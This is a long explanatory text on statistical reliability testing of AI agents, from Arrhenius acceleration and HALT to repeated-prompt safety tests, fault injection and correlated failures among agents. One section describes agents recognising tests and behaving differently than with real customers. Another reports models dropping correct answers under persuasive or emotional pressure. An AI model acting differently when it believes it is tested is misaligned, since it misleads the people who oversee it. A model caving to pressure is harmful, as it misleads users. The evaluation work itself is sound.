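The simplest model assumes that harsh conditions speed up the clock and change nothing else:

$$T_{\text{harsh}} = \frac{T_{\text{normal}}}{AF}$$

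$AF$ is the acceleration factor. If it is 10, every unit fails in a tenth of the usual time, so a 100-hour test is equivalent to 1,000 hours of normal use.

For many electronic parts, engineers can calculate the factor from temperature, because heat speeds up the chemical reactions that damage the part. They use a relationship that Svante Arrhenius discovered in the late 1800s:

$$AF = \exp\left[11605\,E_a\left(\frac{1}{T_1} - \frac{1}{T_2}\right)\right]$$

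$T_1$ is the normal temperature and $T_2$ the test temperature, both in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). The activation energy $E_a$, in electronvolts, describes how strongly the reaction responds to heat, and 11,605 is a physical constant. For example, if a part with an activation energy of 0.7 eV normally runs at 55 °C and is tested at 125 °C, the factor is about 78, so 1,000 hours in the oven correspond to nearly nine years of use.

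Small errors in the activation energy change the factor greatly. It would be 42 at 0.6 and 145 at 0.8, so the same test could represent anywhere from under five years to more than sixteen. Engineers therefore need to know the reaction from physics or from long experience with similar parts. Escobar and Meeker cite Evans's warning that factors of 10 are not unreasonable, but that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination".

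The choice of formula matters as much as the numbers in it. In one of Escobar and Meeker's examples, engineers tested springs by compressing them further than normal. One plausible formula relating compression to life predicted that 10% of the springs would fail by 900 million cycles of normal use, while another predicted 84 million. The test data favoured the first but could not rule out the second.

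### Tests that only look for weaknesses

In highly accelerated life testing, or HALT, engineers shake, heat and cool a product far beyond normal conditions until something breaks. They then find the cause and change the design if that cause could occur in actual use. Despite its name, HALT does not estimate how long a product will last.

The failure times from such a test are of little use for predicting life under normal conditions, because nobody has a formula relating the extreme conditions to ordinary ones, and customers receive a different version of the product from the one that broke. HALT can also cause failures that would never happen in use. Escobar and Meeker mention a company that made a costly effort to remove one.

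Pan and colleagues want accelerated tests to show how an agent's performance degrades and whether its operators can detect, contain and recover from the failures, which is close to the aim of HALT. An agent can pass or fail such a test without anyone calculating an MTBF.

### Three ways to accelerate tests of AI

*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* proposes three kinds of acceleration for AI:

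- **Use rate:** the system does more work per day.
- **Input data:** testers supply noisy, hostile or unusually difficult inputs, such as photographs of identical twins for a face-recognition program.
- **Environment:** the system works in conditions outside its training data.

Pan and colleagues extend the list to agents by adding corrupted memories, web pages that contain traps, and tools that crash, omit results or return wrong values.

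According to the earlier paper, engineers probably cannot speed up aging in software, because software usually does not age. This reasoning applies less to an agent that keeps its memory. AgingBench ran such agents through simulated sessions far faster than most customers would, applying use-rate acceleration to a kind of aging.

### Replacing one long run with many short ones

Use-rate acceleration, which means running a product more often than normal, needs the fewest assumptions. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, it reaches the same number of loads in about ten months. The calculation works if the faster pace does not change how many loads the bearing survives. This kind of calculation would overestimate the normal life of some photocopier parts, which last for more pages when the machine prints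 faster. It would underestimate the life of a toaster tested with no time to cool between slices.

An accelerated test of an agent can miss failures that depend on calendar time. For example, a password that expires after 90 days will not expire in a test that squeezes a year's requests into a week. A fast test can also hit the model provider's usage limits and produce errors that customers would never see.

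Software offers a further shortcut, because a team can run a thousand copies for one hour instead of one copy for a thousand hours. Whether the two tests are equivalent depends on the hazard. Suppose the time to failure follows a Weibull distribution with a scale of 1,000 hours:

| Shape $k$ | Expected failures in 1,000 one-hour runs | Chance of at least one failure in those runs | Chance that one 1,000-hour run fails |
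|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 1 | 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 63% |

With a constant hazard ($k = 1$), the two tests have the same chance of producing a failure. With $k = 2$, each one-hour run has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, so the team would almost certainly see a thousand hours without a failure, even though a 1,000-hour job fails more often than not. With $k = 0.5$, the short runs make the agent look far less reliable than it would be on a long job.

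The reason is visible in the formula for splitting a total time $t$ into $n$ equal runs. When failures in the short runs are rare, their expected number is approximately

$$n\left(\frac{t}{n\theta}\right)^k = n^{1-k}\left(\frac{t}{\theta}\right)^k$$

The number of runs cancels out only when $k = 1$. For other values of $k$, splitting the test time into longer runs reduces the error. With $k = 2$, ten 100-hour runs have a 9.5% chance of producing a failure, while two 500-hour runs have a 39% chance, although both total 1,000 hours.

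Test runs should last about as long as real ones, because the evidence on how an agent's hazard changes during a run is unsettled. The refund agent starts every request afresh, so running a thousand requests in parallel reproduces its normal work exactly, however the hazard changes during a request. For an agent that keeps its memory for months, the team can shorten the gaps between sessions but should not divide the sessions among fresh copies.

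### Asking for the same answer a hundred times

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applied rapid repetition to language models without tools. The test used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 categories of risk such as fraud and privacy violations. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B each answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, a setting that makes word choice as predictable as possible. Each also gave 50 answers at temperature 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged the results.

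At temperature 0, the failure rates of two of the models were:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful content, or no clear refusal of a harmful request | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma failed between 2.5 and 11 times as often as GPT-OSS, depending on how failure was defined. In a quicker test with three answers per prompt, the two had almost equal safety scores, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences in reliability.

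Sampling depth cannot fully explain the difference, however, because an average over three answers has the same expected value as an average over a hundred, though it is less precise. Applying the quick test's scoring rules to the hundred-answer results gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. The gaps between the two tests are too large to be due to chance, so something else, perhaps the judging, probably differed.

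Repetition helps find prompts that fail only occasionally. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 2% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer is 6% in three tries and 87% in a hundred. In all four models, fewer prompts had produced no harmful answers after the longer test.

Broadwater calls the method accelerated because it collects evidence faster. Broadwater treats every answer as an independent trial and does not model wear, drift or accumulated memory. Unlike HALT, the method is meant to estimate a failure rate, but the estimate applies only to requests like the 90 in the test. Broadwater calculates about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma. If only one real query in a thousand resembled the test prompts, such queries would cause about 20 failures per 100,000 real queries.

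In the study, a model's temperature setting also worked poorly as a stress. In a preliminary test, raising it from 0 to 1 increased Gemma's failure rate from 5.5% to 7.6%, an acceleration factor of only 1.4. In the main test, three of the models hardly changed between 0 and 0.8, and GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% to 3%. Engineers can't rule out that a higher setting will make a model fail less often, as they can with heat and a circuit board.

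### Breaking the services an agent depends on

Testers can damage the agent's environment instead of changing the questions. Operators of large websites have long done this in what they call chaos engineering, where they switch off or corrupt parts of a system to see whether the rest keeps working.

AgentChaos (2026), a testing tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues, injects faults into the connection between an agent and its language model. It modifies the responses from the model's provider and leaves the agent's own code unchanged (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026). The tool offers 65 fault settings. When its makers tried it on five agent systems and four models, the share of tasks that agents completed on the first attempt fell by as much as 50 percentage points.

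Truncated and empty replies did more damage than the most severe faults because they passed through the system silently. They were also hard to trace afterwards, and diagnoses of truncation were only 4.3% accurate. The five agent systems ranked in the same order whichever model they used, which supports Pan and colleagues' view that reliability depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

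*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern using a program that sits between an agent and its tools and changes what the tools return. It tested five combinations of model and agent program on twelve types of fault, ten times each. On average they passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to work properly, but only 48% of those in which it returned bad data. An agent that sees an error message knows to try something else, but a plausible wrong figure gives it no reason to.

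An assessor can turn such results into a failure rate by combining them with the frequency of each fault:

$$p_{\text{added}} = \sum_j P(\text{fault } j)\,P(\text{failure} \mid \text{fault } j)$$

Suppose a tool breaks down in 1 in 200 of the shop's runs and returns bad data in 1 in 500. If the refund agent coped as well as the average agent in AgentCheck, breakdowns would make 0.04% of all runs fail and bad data would make 0.1% fail, so the rarer fault would cause more than twice as many failures. Bad data is also harder to count, because a log records a timeout as an error but a plausible wrong figure as a normal reply.

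### Measuring how long a model withstands pressure

Tests can also record when a failure happens. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) asked nine models 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. When a model's first answer was correct, they tried to make it change that answer with up to eight follow-up messages, including misleading claims, appeals to experts and emotional pleas. A model failed on the first turn when it gave an inconsistent answer, and a model that stayed consistent through all eight turns counted as still working at the end of the test.

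They then fitted accelerated failure time models, which use the same idea as the acceleration factor in hardware tests. Each feature of a conversation multiplies the time to failure:

$$\ln T = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$$

The location $\mu$ depends on the model, the subject and the wording of the messages, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation with scale $\sigma$. For 87% of pairs of conversations, the Weibull version correctly predicted which would fail first. It also predicted survival more accurately than a model in which each feature multiplies the hazard.

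Abrupt changes of meaning from one message to the next were the strongest predictor of failure. For GPT-4o, such a change cut the estimated time to failure by about 85%. The choice of messages may partly explain this. They followed eight fixed patterns, so an abrupt change could simply mark the switch to a more persuasive one.

A second finding is less convincing. Li and colleagues added up the changes in meaning in each conversation and concluded that a larger total protects the model, lengthening the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. But the total can only grow as a conversation continues, so longer conversations will have larger totals even if the changes have no effect.

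The fitted model can also warn of failures. At each turn, it calculates the chance of a failure in the next two turns, given that none has happened yet. On 140 recorded conversations that the researchers had held back, it gave a warning before 76% of the failures, typically two turns ahead, but also in 19% of the conversations that never failed. A company could use such warnings to bring in staff, although nobody has yet tested whether that prevents failures.

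Every conversation in the study was adversarial, so its acceleration factors only compare one kind of pressure with another. To estimate a factor relative to ordinary use, the researchers would have needed some conversations in which nobody pressed the model to change its mind.

### Weighting hard cases by how often they occur

Without a law like Arrhenius's, there are two ways to estimate the normal failure rate from a deliberately difficult test. The first is to weight each kind of case by how often it occurs in actual use, as the shop did with its 10,000 tests before launch.

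Because the shop concentrated on hard cases, its weighted estimate of the failure rate is only about as precise as one from 4,200 requests chosen at random, less than half the number it tested. But its engineers had 247 failures to study, whereas 10,000 random requests would have produced about 30. Concentrating on hard cases therefore suits a team that still has faults to fix, but not one that only needs the failure rate.

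Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, show how fragile such calculations become with little data. They used weights for a different purpose, to find mixtures of tasks on which an agent program loses its advantage. A standard measure of what remains after weighting is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

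If all the weights $w_i$ are equal, the effective sample size is the actual number of tasks. In a study of τ-bench, weighting reduced 40 tasks to an effective sample of about 20. Even without weighting, one agent program's lead of 3.75 percentage points on the first 40 tasks disappeared on another 40. The researchers did not confirm an advantage for any program or a stable description of where it would fail.

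Xu and colleagues also point out that weights can cover only the types of task in the test. If the shop never tests a refund for an order that two people paid for, it can't use weights to find out how its agent handles one.

### Forecasting rare failures from the riskiest requests

The second route is to use ordinary requests and measure how close the agent came to failing on each one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that appear among many thousands of queries but not in a test of a few hundred. A query that gets a safe answer once may still get a harmful one in a small share of attempts. They call this share the query's elicitation probability. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

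Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that, for large $n$, it follows a power law:

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-c}$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives a reason to expect this pattern under fairly general conditions. The researchers estimate $C$ and $c$ from the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the curve to larger numbers of queries.

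For example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Between these two points, $-\ln Q$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of a quarter. If each further tenfold increase in $n$ reduces it by a quarter again, the riskiest query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2%. A user who sent that last query 50 times would probably get at least one harmful answer, although the test may have produced none.

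Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the queries.

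Some errors were very large, and the average was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the simpler method. The results also depend on chance in the sampling, because the method uses only ten queries. The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as later ones, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from each refusal.

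Applying the method to agents would take many runs. For much of their work, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model, without generating thousands of answers. An agent's run also depends on what its tools return, so a team would have to repeat the run. Measuring a failure probability of 0.1% for one request takes several thousand runs, and the method needs such measurements for the riskiest requests in a sample of hundreds. A company could do this for a few short, high-risk tasks in a simulated environment, but hardly for day-long projects.

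### No known law connects stress to failure

Neither route uses results from harsher conditions to predict performance in milder ones. That would require a formula for how an agent's failure rate changes with stress, and no one has established one that works across agents.

A simple case shows how far a guess can go wrong. Suppose each of the refund agent's six tool calls times out with probability $q$, the agent tries once more, and the run fails if the second attempt also times out. If timeouts are independent, the chance that a run fails is

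$$1 - (1 - q^2)^6$$

In a stress test with the timeout rate $q$ at 20%, about 22% of runs fail. If timeouts in normal use are 40 times rarer, at 0.5%, the formula predicts that 0.015% of runs will fail. The failure rate drops by far more than a factor of 40 because a run fails only when two timeouts occur in a row. If the shop simply divided the stress-test failure rate by 40, it would expect 0.54% of runs to fail, which is 36 times the formula's result.

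The formula could also be wrong because real timeouts tend to cluster. An overloaded payment service is likely to still be overloaded a second later. If half of all second attempts also time out, 1.5% of runs will fail, a hundred times the predicted share. The shop can find out from its logs how often second attempts time out, because timeouts are easy to define and count. It can't scale down the effect of a confusing message or a misleading web page in the same way, because nobody knows how to measure a 40-fold reduction in how misleading a page is.

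Testing at several levels of stress, including one close to normal, would at least show whether the failure rate changes smoothly. Escobar and Meeker recommend keeping test conditions as close to normal as possible. They also warn that accelerated test data usually have little power to reveal a wrong statistical model, particularly near normal conditions.

### Failures that exist only in the test

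Harsh conditions can also cause failures of a different kind. In one of Escobar and Meeker's examples, engineers tested light-emitting diodes at several temperatures and currents, and a new type of failure appeared at the highest combination. The engineers had to leave out the results from that combination because including them gave physically impossible estimates of life in normal use.

Stress tests can also make agents fail in ways that ordinary use would not. If testers pad every message with 200 pages of irrelevant text, the refund agent may stop following the shop's rules, but customers who write three lines will never cause that failure. Fixing it could even do harm, for instance if the engineers make the agent ignore long attachments that occasionally contain a receipt. Before using a stress failure in a calculation, the shop should check its real logs for similar mistakes. If there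 are none, it should leave the failure out of the rate for ordinary customers, though the failure may still be worth fixing if an attacker could provoke it.

Different kinds of failure also respond differently to the same stress. Longer messages might double the rate of wrong amounts but leave the rate of skipped identity checks unchanged. A single acceleration factor would then be wrong for at least one of these two kinds of failure.

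### When an agent can recognise a test

Unlike a circuit board in an oven, a language model may behave differently if the text it reads contains signs of a test, such as a customer called Test User or an implausible series of broken tools. Testing software can add other signs. The fault injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), for example, labels its altered responses so that logging programs can distinguish them from real faults. Testers who use such labels have to keep them out of the text the agent reads.

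Agents are particularly likely to recognise stress tests, because these tests are unusual by design. An agent that recognises one might follow the rules more carefully than it would with real customers, or take more risks if it assumes the payments aren't real.

Suppose the refund agent recognises 60% of its tests as tests and fails 0.1% of those, but fails 0.5% of the tests it mistakes for real requests. The measured failure rate will be 0.26%, while customers will experience a rate near 0.5%. Running more tests will narrow the confidence interval around 0.26% but won't correct the error.

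Comparing tests with actual use is a more direct check. The shop can replay a sample of last month's requests in its test environment, with realistic names, dates and order histories, and see whether the agent makes the same decisions and fails as often as it did originally. A difference would show that the test environment changes the agent's behaviour, though not why.

Research on self-driving cars offers a model for comparing simulated tests with physical ones. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* cites work by Fremont and colleagues, who repeated simulated driving tests on a real track. Of the tests that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, but only 62.5% of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track. A failure rate taken directly from the simulator would therefore have been wrong, even though the simulator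 identified safe situations well.

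## Deciding how much evidence a reliability claim needs

Before the online shop lets its refund agent pay customers, it has to decide how many tests the agent must pass. The number depends on the failure rate the shop wants to rule out and on how often it will tolerate a bad agent passing by luck.

Let $R$ be the lowest success rate the shop will accept. If an agent's true success rate is exactly $R$ and its runs are independent, it has a probability of $R^n$ of completing $n$ runs without a failure. A worse agent has a smaller chance. At a confidence level $C$ of 95%, the shop wants a substandard agent to pass at most 5% of the time, so $R^n$ must be no more than $1-C$. Solving for $n$ gives

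$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

For a success rate of 99%, the result is 298.1, so the shop needs 299 runs without a failure. A success rate of 99.9% takes 2,995 runs, and 99.99% takes 29,956. Since $\ln(0.05)$ is about −3, dividing 3 by the highest acceptable failure rate gives nearly the same numbers.

For an agent that runs continuously with a constant hazard, the chance of $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-T/\text{MTBF}}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives an MTBF of about $T/3$. If an agent watches servers for 2,000 hours without failing, that run therefore supports a claim of only about 670 hours between failures, at 95% confidence.

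Claims about a long series of future tasks need much more evidence. To support the claim that an agent has a 95% chance of processing the next 200 invoices without paying a wrong amount, an assessor needs about 11,700 failure-free runs, or 58 for each invoice in the claim.

### Good agents that fail the test

A test that allows no failures often rejects agents that meet the requirement. If the shop requires 99% and the agent's true failure rate is 0.5%, the agent will pass 299 runs only 22% of the time. Longer tests can allow a few failures and still give 95% confidence:

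| Failures allowed | Runs needed for 99% reliability | Chance of passing with a true failure rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing with a true failure rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

The shop has to choose a row before testing begins. If it repeats the 299-run test each time the agent fails it, an agent with a failure rate of 1% has a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If engineers repair the agent after a failure, the repaired agent is a new configuration, and the count restarts from zero.

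Sequential tests let an assessor stop early under rules that account for repeated looks at the data. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, calculate that one such test needs about 58 runs to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 95% one, compared with 184 for a standard fixed-length test. They also describe a method that remains valid whenever the assessor stops, which suits a team that watches results as they arrive.

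When a test has produced failures, the decision should be based on the upper limit of the failure rate rather than the estimate. Zhao gives the example of a customer-support service that must show a serious failure rate below 2.5%. The estimate is 1.8%, but the 95% upper limit is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance, though it does not show that the service is unacceptable either. Twelve failures in about 670 conversations would give roughly these figures. If the same failure rate held over 1,500 conversations, the upper limit would fall just below 2.5%.

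### The limits of testing

Some systems need failure rates too low to confirm by testing in a practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, which gives an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait over a million years on average to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

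Reliability growth models do not avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli extended a growth curve from an earlier experiment and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, even if the curve held that far beyond the data.

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) makes the related argument that requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the limits of what engineers can achieve and, more often, of what they can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate through statistical testing.

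A short calculation illustrates how little a clean record proves about the distant future. Suppose an assessor starts out considering every failure rate equally likely. After $n$ runs without a failure, the probability that the next $m$ runs will also succeed is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 299 clean runs, the chance of another 299 is about 50%, and the chance of another 30 is 91%. A more optimistic starting belief would raise these figures, but the assessor would have to justify it with evidence from outside the test.

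Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly on each input, because testers can compress many years of use into a short test. For software that acts once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, the testing time they calculated drops from over a million years to 16 days. They expected few real-time systems to qualify, partly because systems that act less often usually take longer to process each input, and partly because someone has to check every answer.

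Many agents come closer to this exception than aircraft software does. Suppose an agent handles one request an hour and must fail less than once in 10 million hours. Showing this takes about 30 million failure-free runs. If each run takes five minutes, 10,000 parallel copies would finish in ten and a half days. At 10 cents per run, the test would cost $3 million. If the limit were one failure in a billion hours, the same copies would need almost three years and the test would cost $300 million.

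Running many copies of an agent therefore lets assessors learn more about its reliability when its runs are short and separate, but it cannot replace months of operation by an agent that keeps its memory. Assessors also need more than computing power to find millions of realistic requests and judge the results correctly.

An oracle that catches 90% of failures raises the requirement only from 299 runs to 332. But if the oracle misses every failure of one kind, such as refunds that follow an outdated policy, no number of runs will provide evidence about that kind.

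### Evidence lost to dependence between runs

The formula for $n$ counts independent runs, but ten runs of the same request are not independent. Zhao notes that even different requests can share a customer, an incident, a set of retrieved documents or a server. Runs that share these tend to fail or succeed together.

If testers run each of several requests $r$ times, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same request, the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise estimate is approximately

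$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (r-1)\rho}$$

If the shop runs 300 requests ten times each, it could get 3,000 runs without a failure. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same request, the effective sample size is 3,000/5.5, or 545. The test then rules out a failure rate above about 0.55%, rather than one above 0.1%. Running each request 1,000 times would increase the total to 300,000 runs but the effective sample size only to 599. The shop would learn far more by running 3,000 different requests once each.

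A failure-free test also gives no estimate of $\rho$, because every outcome is the same. The assessor has to take the correlation from earlier tests that included failures or, more cautiously, count each request once.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

Both the mix of future requests and the assessor's starting beliefs are usually uncertain. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026; first version 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method that carries both kinds of uncertainty through to the final result.

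The assessor begins by sorting tasks into domains, such as coding and reading, and dividing each domain into subdomains. Results in one subdomain provide information about others in the same domain, but not about other domains. If the model succeeds on $C$ of $N$ tasks in a subdomain, its estimated success rate there is

$$\frac{C + \mu\nu}{N + \nu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical success rate in the domain, and $\nu$ is the weight given to that rate, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier tasks. For example, a model that passes all 20 tests in a subdomain has a raw success rate of 100%. If $\mu$ is 90% and $\nu$ is 20, the estimate becomes 38/40, or 95%. With 2,000 tests, the adjustment would barely change the raw rate.

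HIP-LLM assigns probability distributions to $\mu$ and $\nu$ instead of fixing their values. It tries many versions of those distributions within limits the assessor sets, and updates each version with the test results. The lowest and highest answers become the bounds.

The bounds narrow as test data accumulates, as a simpler case shows. An assessor with 9 successes in 10 tests might be willing to add one to three imaginary successes and one to three imaginary failures. The estimate then lies between 71% (10/14) and 86% (12/14). With 900 successes in 1,000 tests, it lies between 89.7% and 89.9%, so the starting beliefs no longer matter much.

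HIP-LLM then combines the subdomain success rates into domain rates, and those into an overall rate, weighted by the operational profile. The weights can be fixed numbers or distributions. To estimate the chance of completing every future task, HIP-LLM raises the overall rate to the power of the number of tasks and averages over the remaining uncertainty.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on four models, with two sets of coding tasks and two of reading tasks. Their clearest result is that the operational profile affects some models' reliability more than others'. GPT-4o's uneven reading scores, described earlier, come from this study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same two reading tests, so changing the mix made little difference to its reliability.

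Other results are less dependable. The paper puts every model's chance of success on the next task at 80% or more, but applying its own weights to GPT-4o's test scores gives about 68%. In simulations with a known success rate of 58.6% and 1,900 tests, HIP-LLM's middle estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, while a much simpler model gave 57.8%. With ten times as many tests, some of HIP-LLM's middle estimates fell outside their own 90% intervals, which points to an error in the calculation or the table. The experiments show how to express uncertainty, but they are weak evidence that HIP-LLM is more accurate.

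HIP-LLM also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session and that outcomes are independent once the success rates are known. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agents with memory or tools can violate this assumption. One remedy they describe is to treat a whole interaction as a single trial. This works for the refund agent because nothing carries over between runs.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the independence assumption can matter. The study used HIP-LLM to assess three models that read official hazard statements for chemicals. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs, but those runs covered only nine substances. Treating the runs as independent gave bounds of 0.05% to 3.6% on its failure rate. Treating each substance as one observation gave bounds of 0.4% to 33.5%.

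### When evidence expires

Pan and colleagues say that evidence expires when the model, document collection or tools change. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise guarantee reliability only while the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents stay the same.

Zhao distinguishes changes to the service, its use and the way assessors measure it, because each can invalidate a different part of the assessment. For the refund agent, this distinction could save a good deal of work:

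| What changes | What the shop can keep | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of requests | The failure rate for each kind of request | The weighted total |
| The definition of a failure | Full records of the runs | The judgements |
| One tool | Perhaps the results for requests that do not use it | Tests of requests that use it, and a sample of the others |
| The model | The test requests, oracle and operational profile | The runs |

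The first row works only if the shop has already tested every kind of request. The third row is uncertain because the model may read a tool's description in every run, so changing the description could affect requests that never call the tool.

The old results may justify some confidence in the new version even after the model changes. Zhao points to research on transferring evidence between versions, including when engineers replace software with a version they believe is better. The details depend on the method, but a simplified calculation shows why the old results matter.

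Suppose the shop is 95% sure that the old version fails less than 0.1% of the time, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. It can then be at least 85% sure that the new version also meets the 0.1% limit, because the chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%. The shop then completes 300 runs of the new version without a failure. These runs raise its confidence to about 99% if an unacceptable version would fail 1% of the time, but only to 88% if an unacceptable version would fail 0.2% of the time.

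A short test after an update can therefore rule out a large deterioration but not a small one. The calculation also depends on the 90%, which the shop should base on how earlier updates turned out. If two of the last ten updates made the agent worse, 90% is too high.

### Two checkers that miss the same errors

Engineers often try to reach high reliability by combining parts that are less reliable. The shop could have two agents check every refund and stop the payment if either finds an error. If each misses 10% of errors independently, both miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

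$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p$ at 10% and $\rho$ at 0.5, both checkers miss 1% plus 4.5%, or 5.5%, of errors. Better checkers do not solve the problem, because at this correlation the second still misses at least half of the errors that the first one misses. If each misses only 1% of errors, both miss about 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent.

A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason, such as an outdated policy page that two checkers both read. Adding more checkers with the same weakness does not help. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors, including 5% that every checker misses because of a shared cause, and the other misses are independent. Two checkers together miss 5.3% of errors, and three miss 5.0%. If all misses were independent, adding a third checker would reduce the share of errors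 missed from 1% to 0.1%.

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write the same program. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in 1986 and found that independently written programs failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. One likely reason is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems with extremely low failure rates.

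### Shared failures among agents

Two agents built on the same model have even more in common than two programs by separate teams. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the effect on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. One agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code scored both. The first agent always used Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, while the second varied:

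| Second agent's model | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both would fail if independent | Both fail, among tasks where either fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 37% | 36% | 15% | 90% |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 51% | 38% | 20% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B (different company) | 37% | 33% | 14% | 79% |

A second copy of the same model added very little protection. A different model helped, but the two agents still failed together nearly twice as often in the middle row, and more than twice as often in the last row, as they would have if their failures were independent.

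The last column misleadingly makes choosing a model from a different company look worse than staying with the same one, because Ministral failed more often on its own, which lowers the share of failures that the two agents had in common. On a measure that does not depend on the individual failure rates, the difference between the two companies was too small to distinguish from chance.

Some of the shared failures could have come from the handover, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But the researchers also tested agents that worked separately on the same task, and those agents also failed together most often when they shared a model. The models in the main test were small and failed on more than a third of the tasks, so the percentages may not apply to stronger models.

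The same correlation helps when both agents have to succeed. The two copies of Mistral Small both succeeded on 60% of tasks, while multiplying their success rates would give 38%. An assessor who assumes independence will therefore underestimate the reliability of a chain of similar agents and overestimate the reliability of a group that is supposed to catch one another's mistakes.

A company that neither assumes nor measures how its agents' failures overlap can claim very little about their combined reliability. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, their failures could fall on different tasks, so that all four never succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues record how often pairs and groups of three succeed on the same task, then calculate the lowest overall reliability consistent with those records. In one set of 717 tasks, data on individual agents and pairs showed that all four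 must succeed together at least 25% of the time, and adding groups of three raised this minimum to 41%. The observed rate was 53%. If a company can run the complete system, counting its successes is simpler and usually more informative.

### Voting and the best single agent

Redundant agents can also vote. Tunctürk and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, read the same chemical records and kept each hazard statement that a majority reported. Gemini failed on 7 of 87 runs and Qwen on 30 of 90. The vote failed once in 90 runs, but GPT-5-mini alone never failed.

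Voting protected the system from its weaker agents but did not clearly improve on its best one. A designer should therefore compare a group with the best available agent rather than with the group's average. The comparison can change if nobody knows in advance which agent is best, or if an update changes which one is best.

The voting program can also fail. In Tunctürk and colleagues' model, a voter that fails on 5% of requests would remove most of the three-agent group's advantage over Gemini. Adding agents cannot bring the system's failure rate below the voter's. The actual vote failed only once, after a server error stopped Gemini from answering. The two remaining agents then had to agree, but Qwen omitted a statement.

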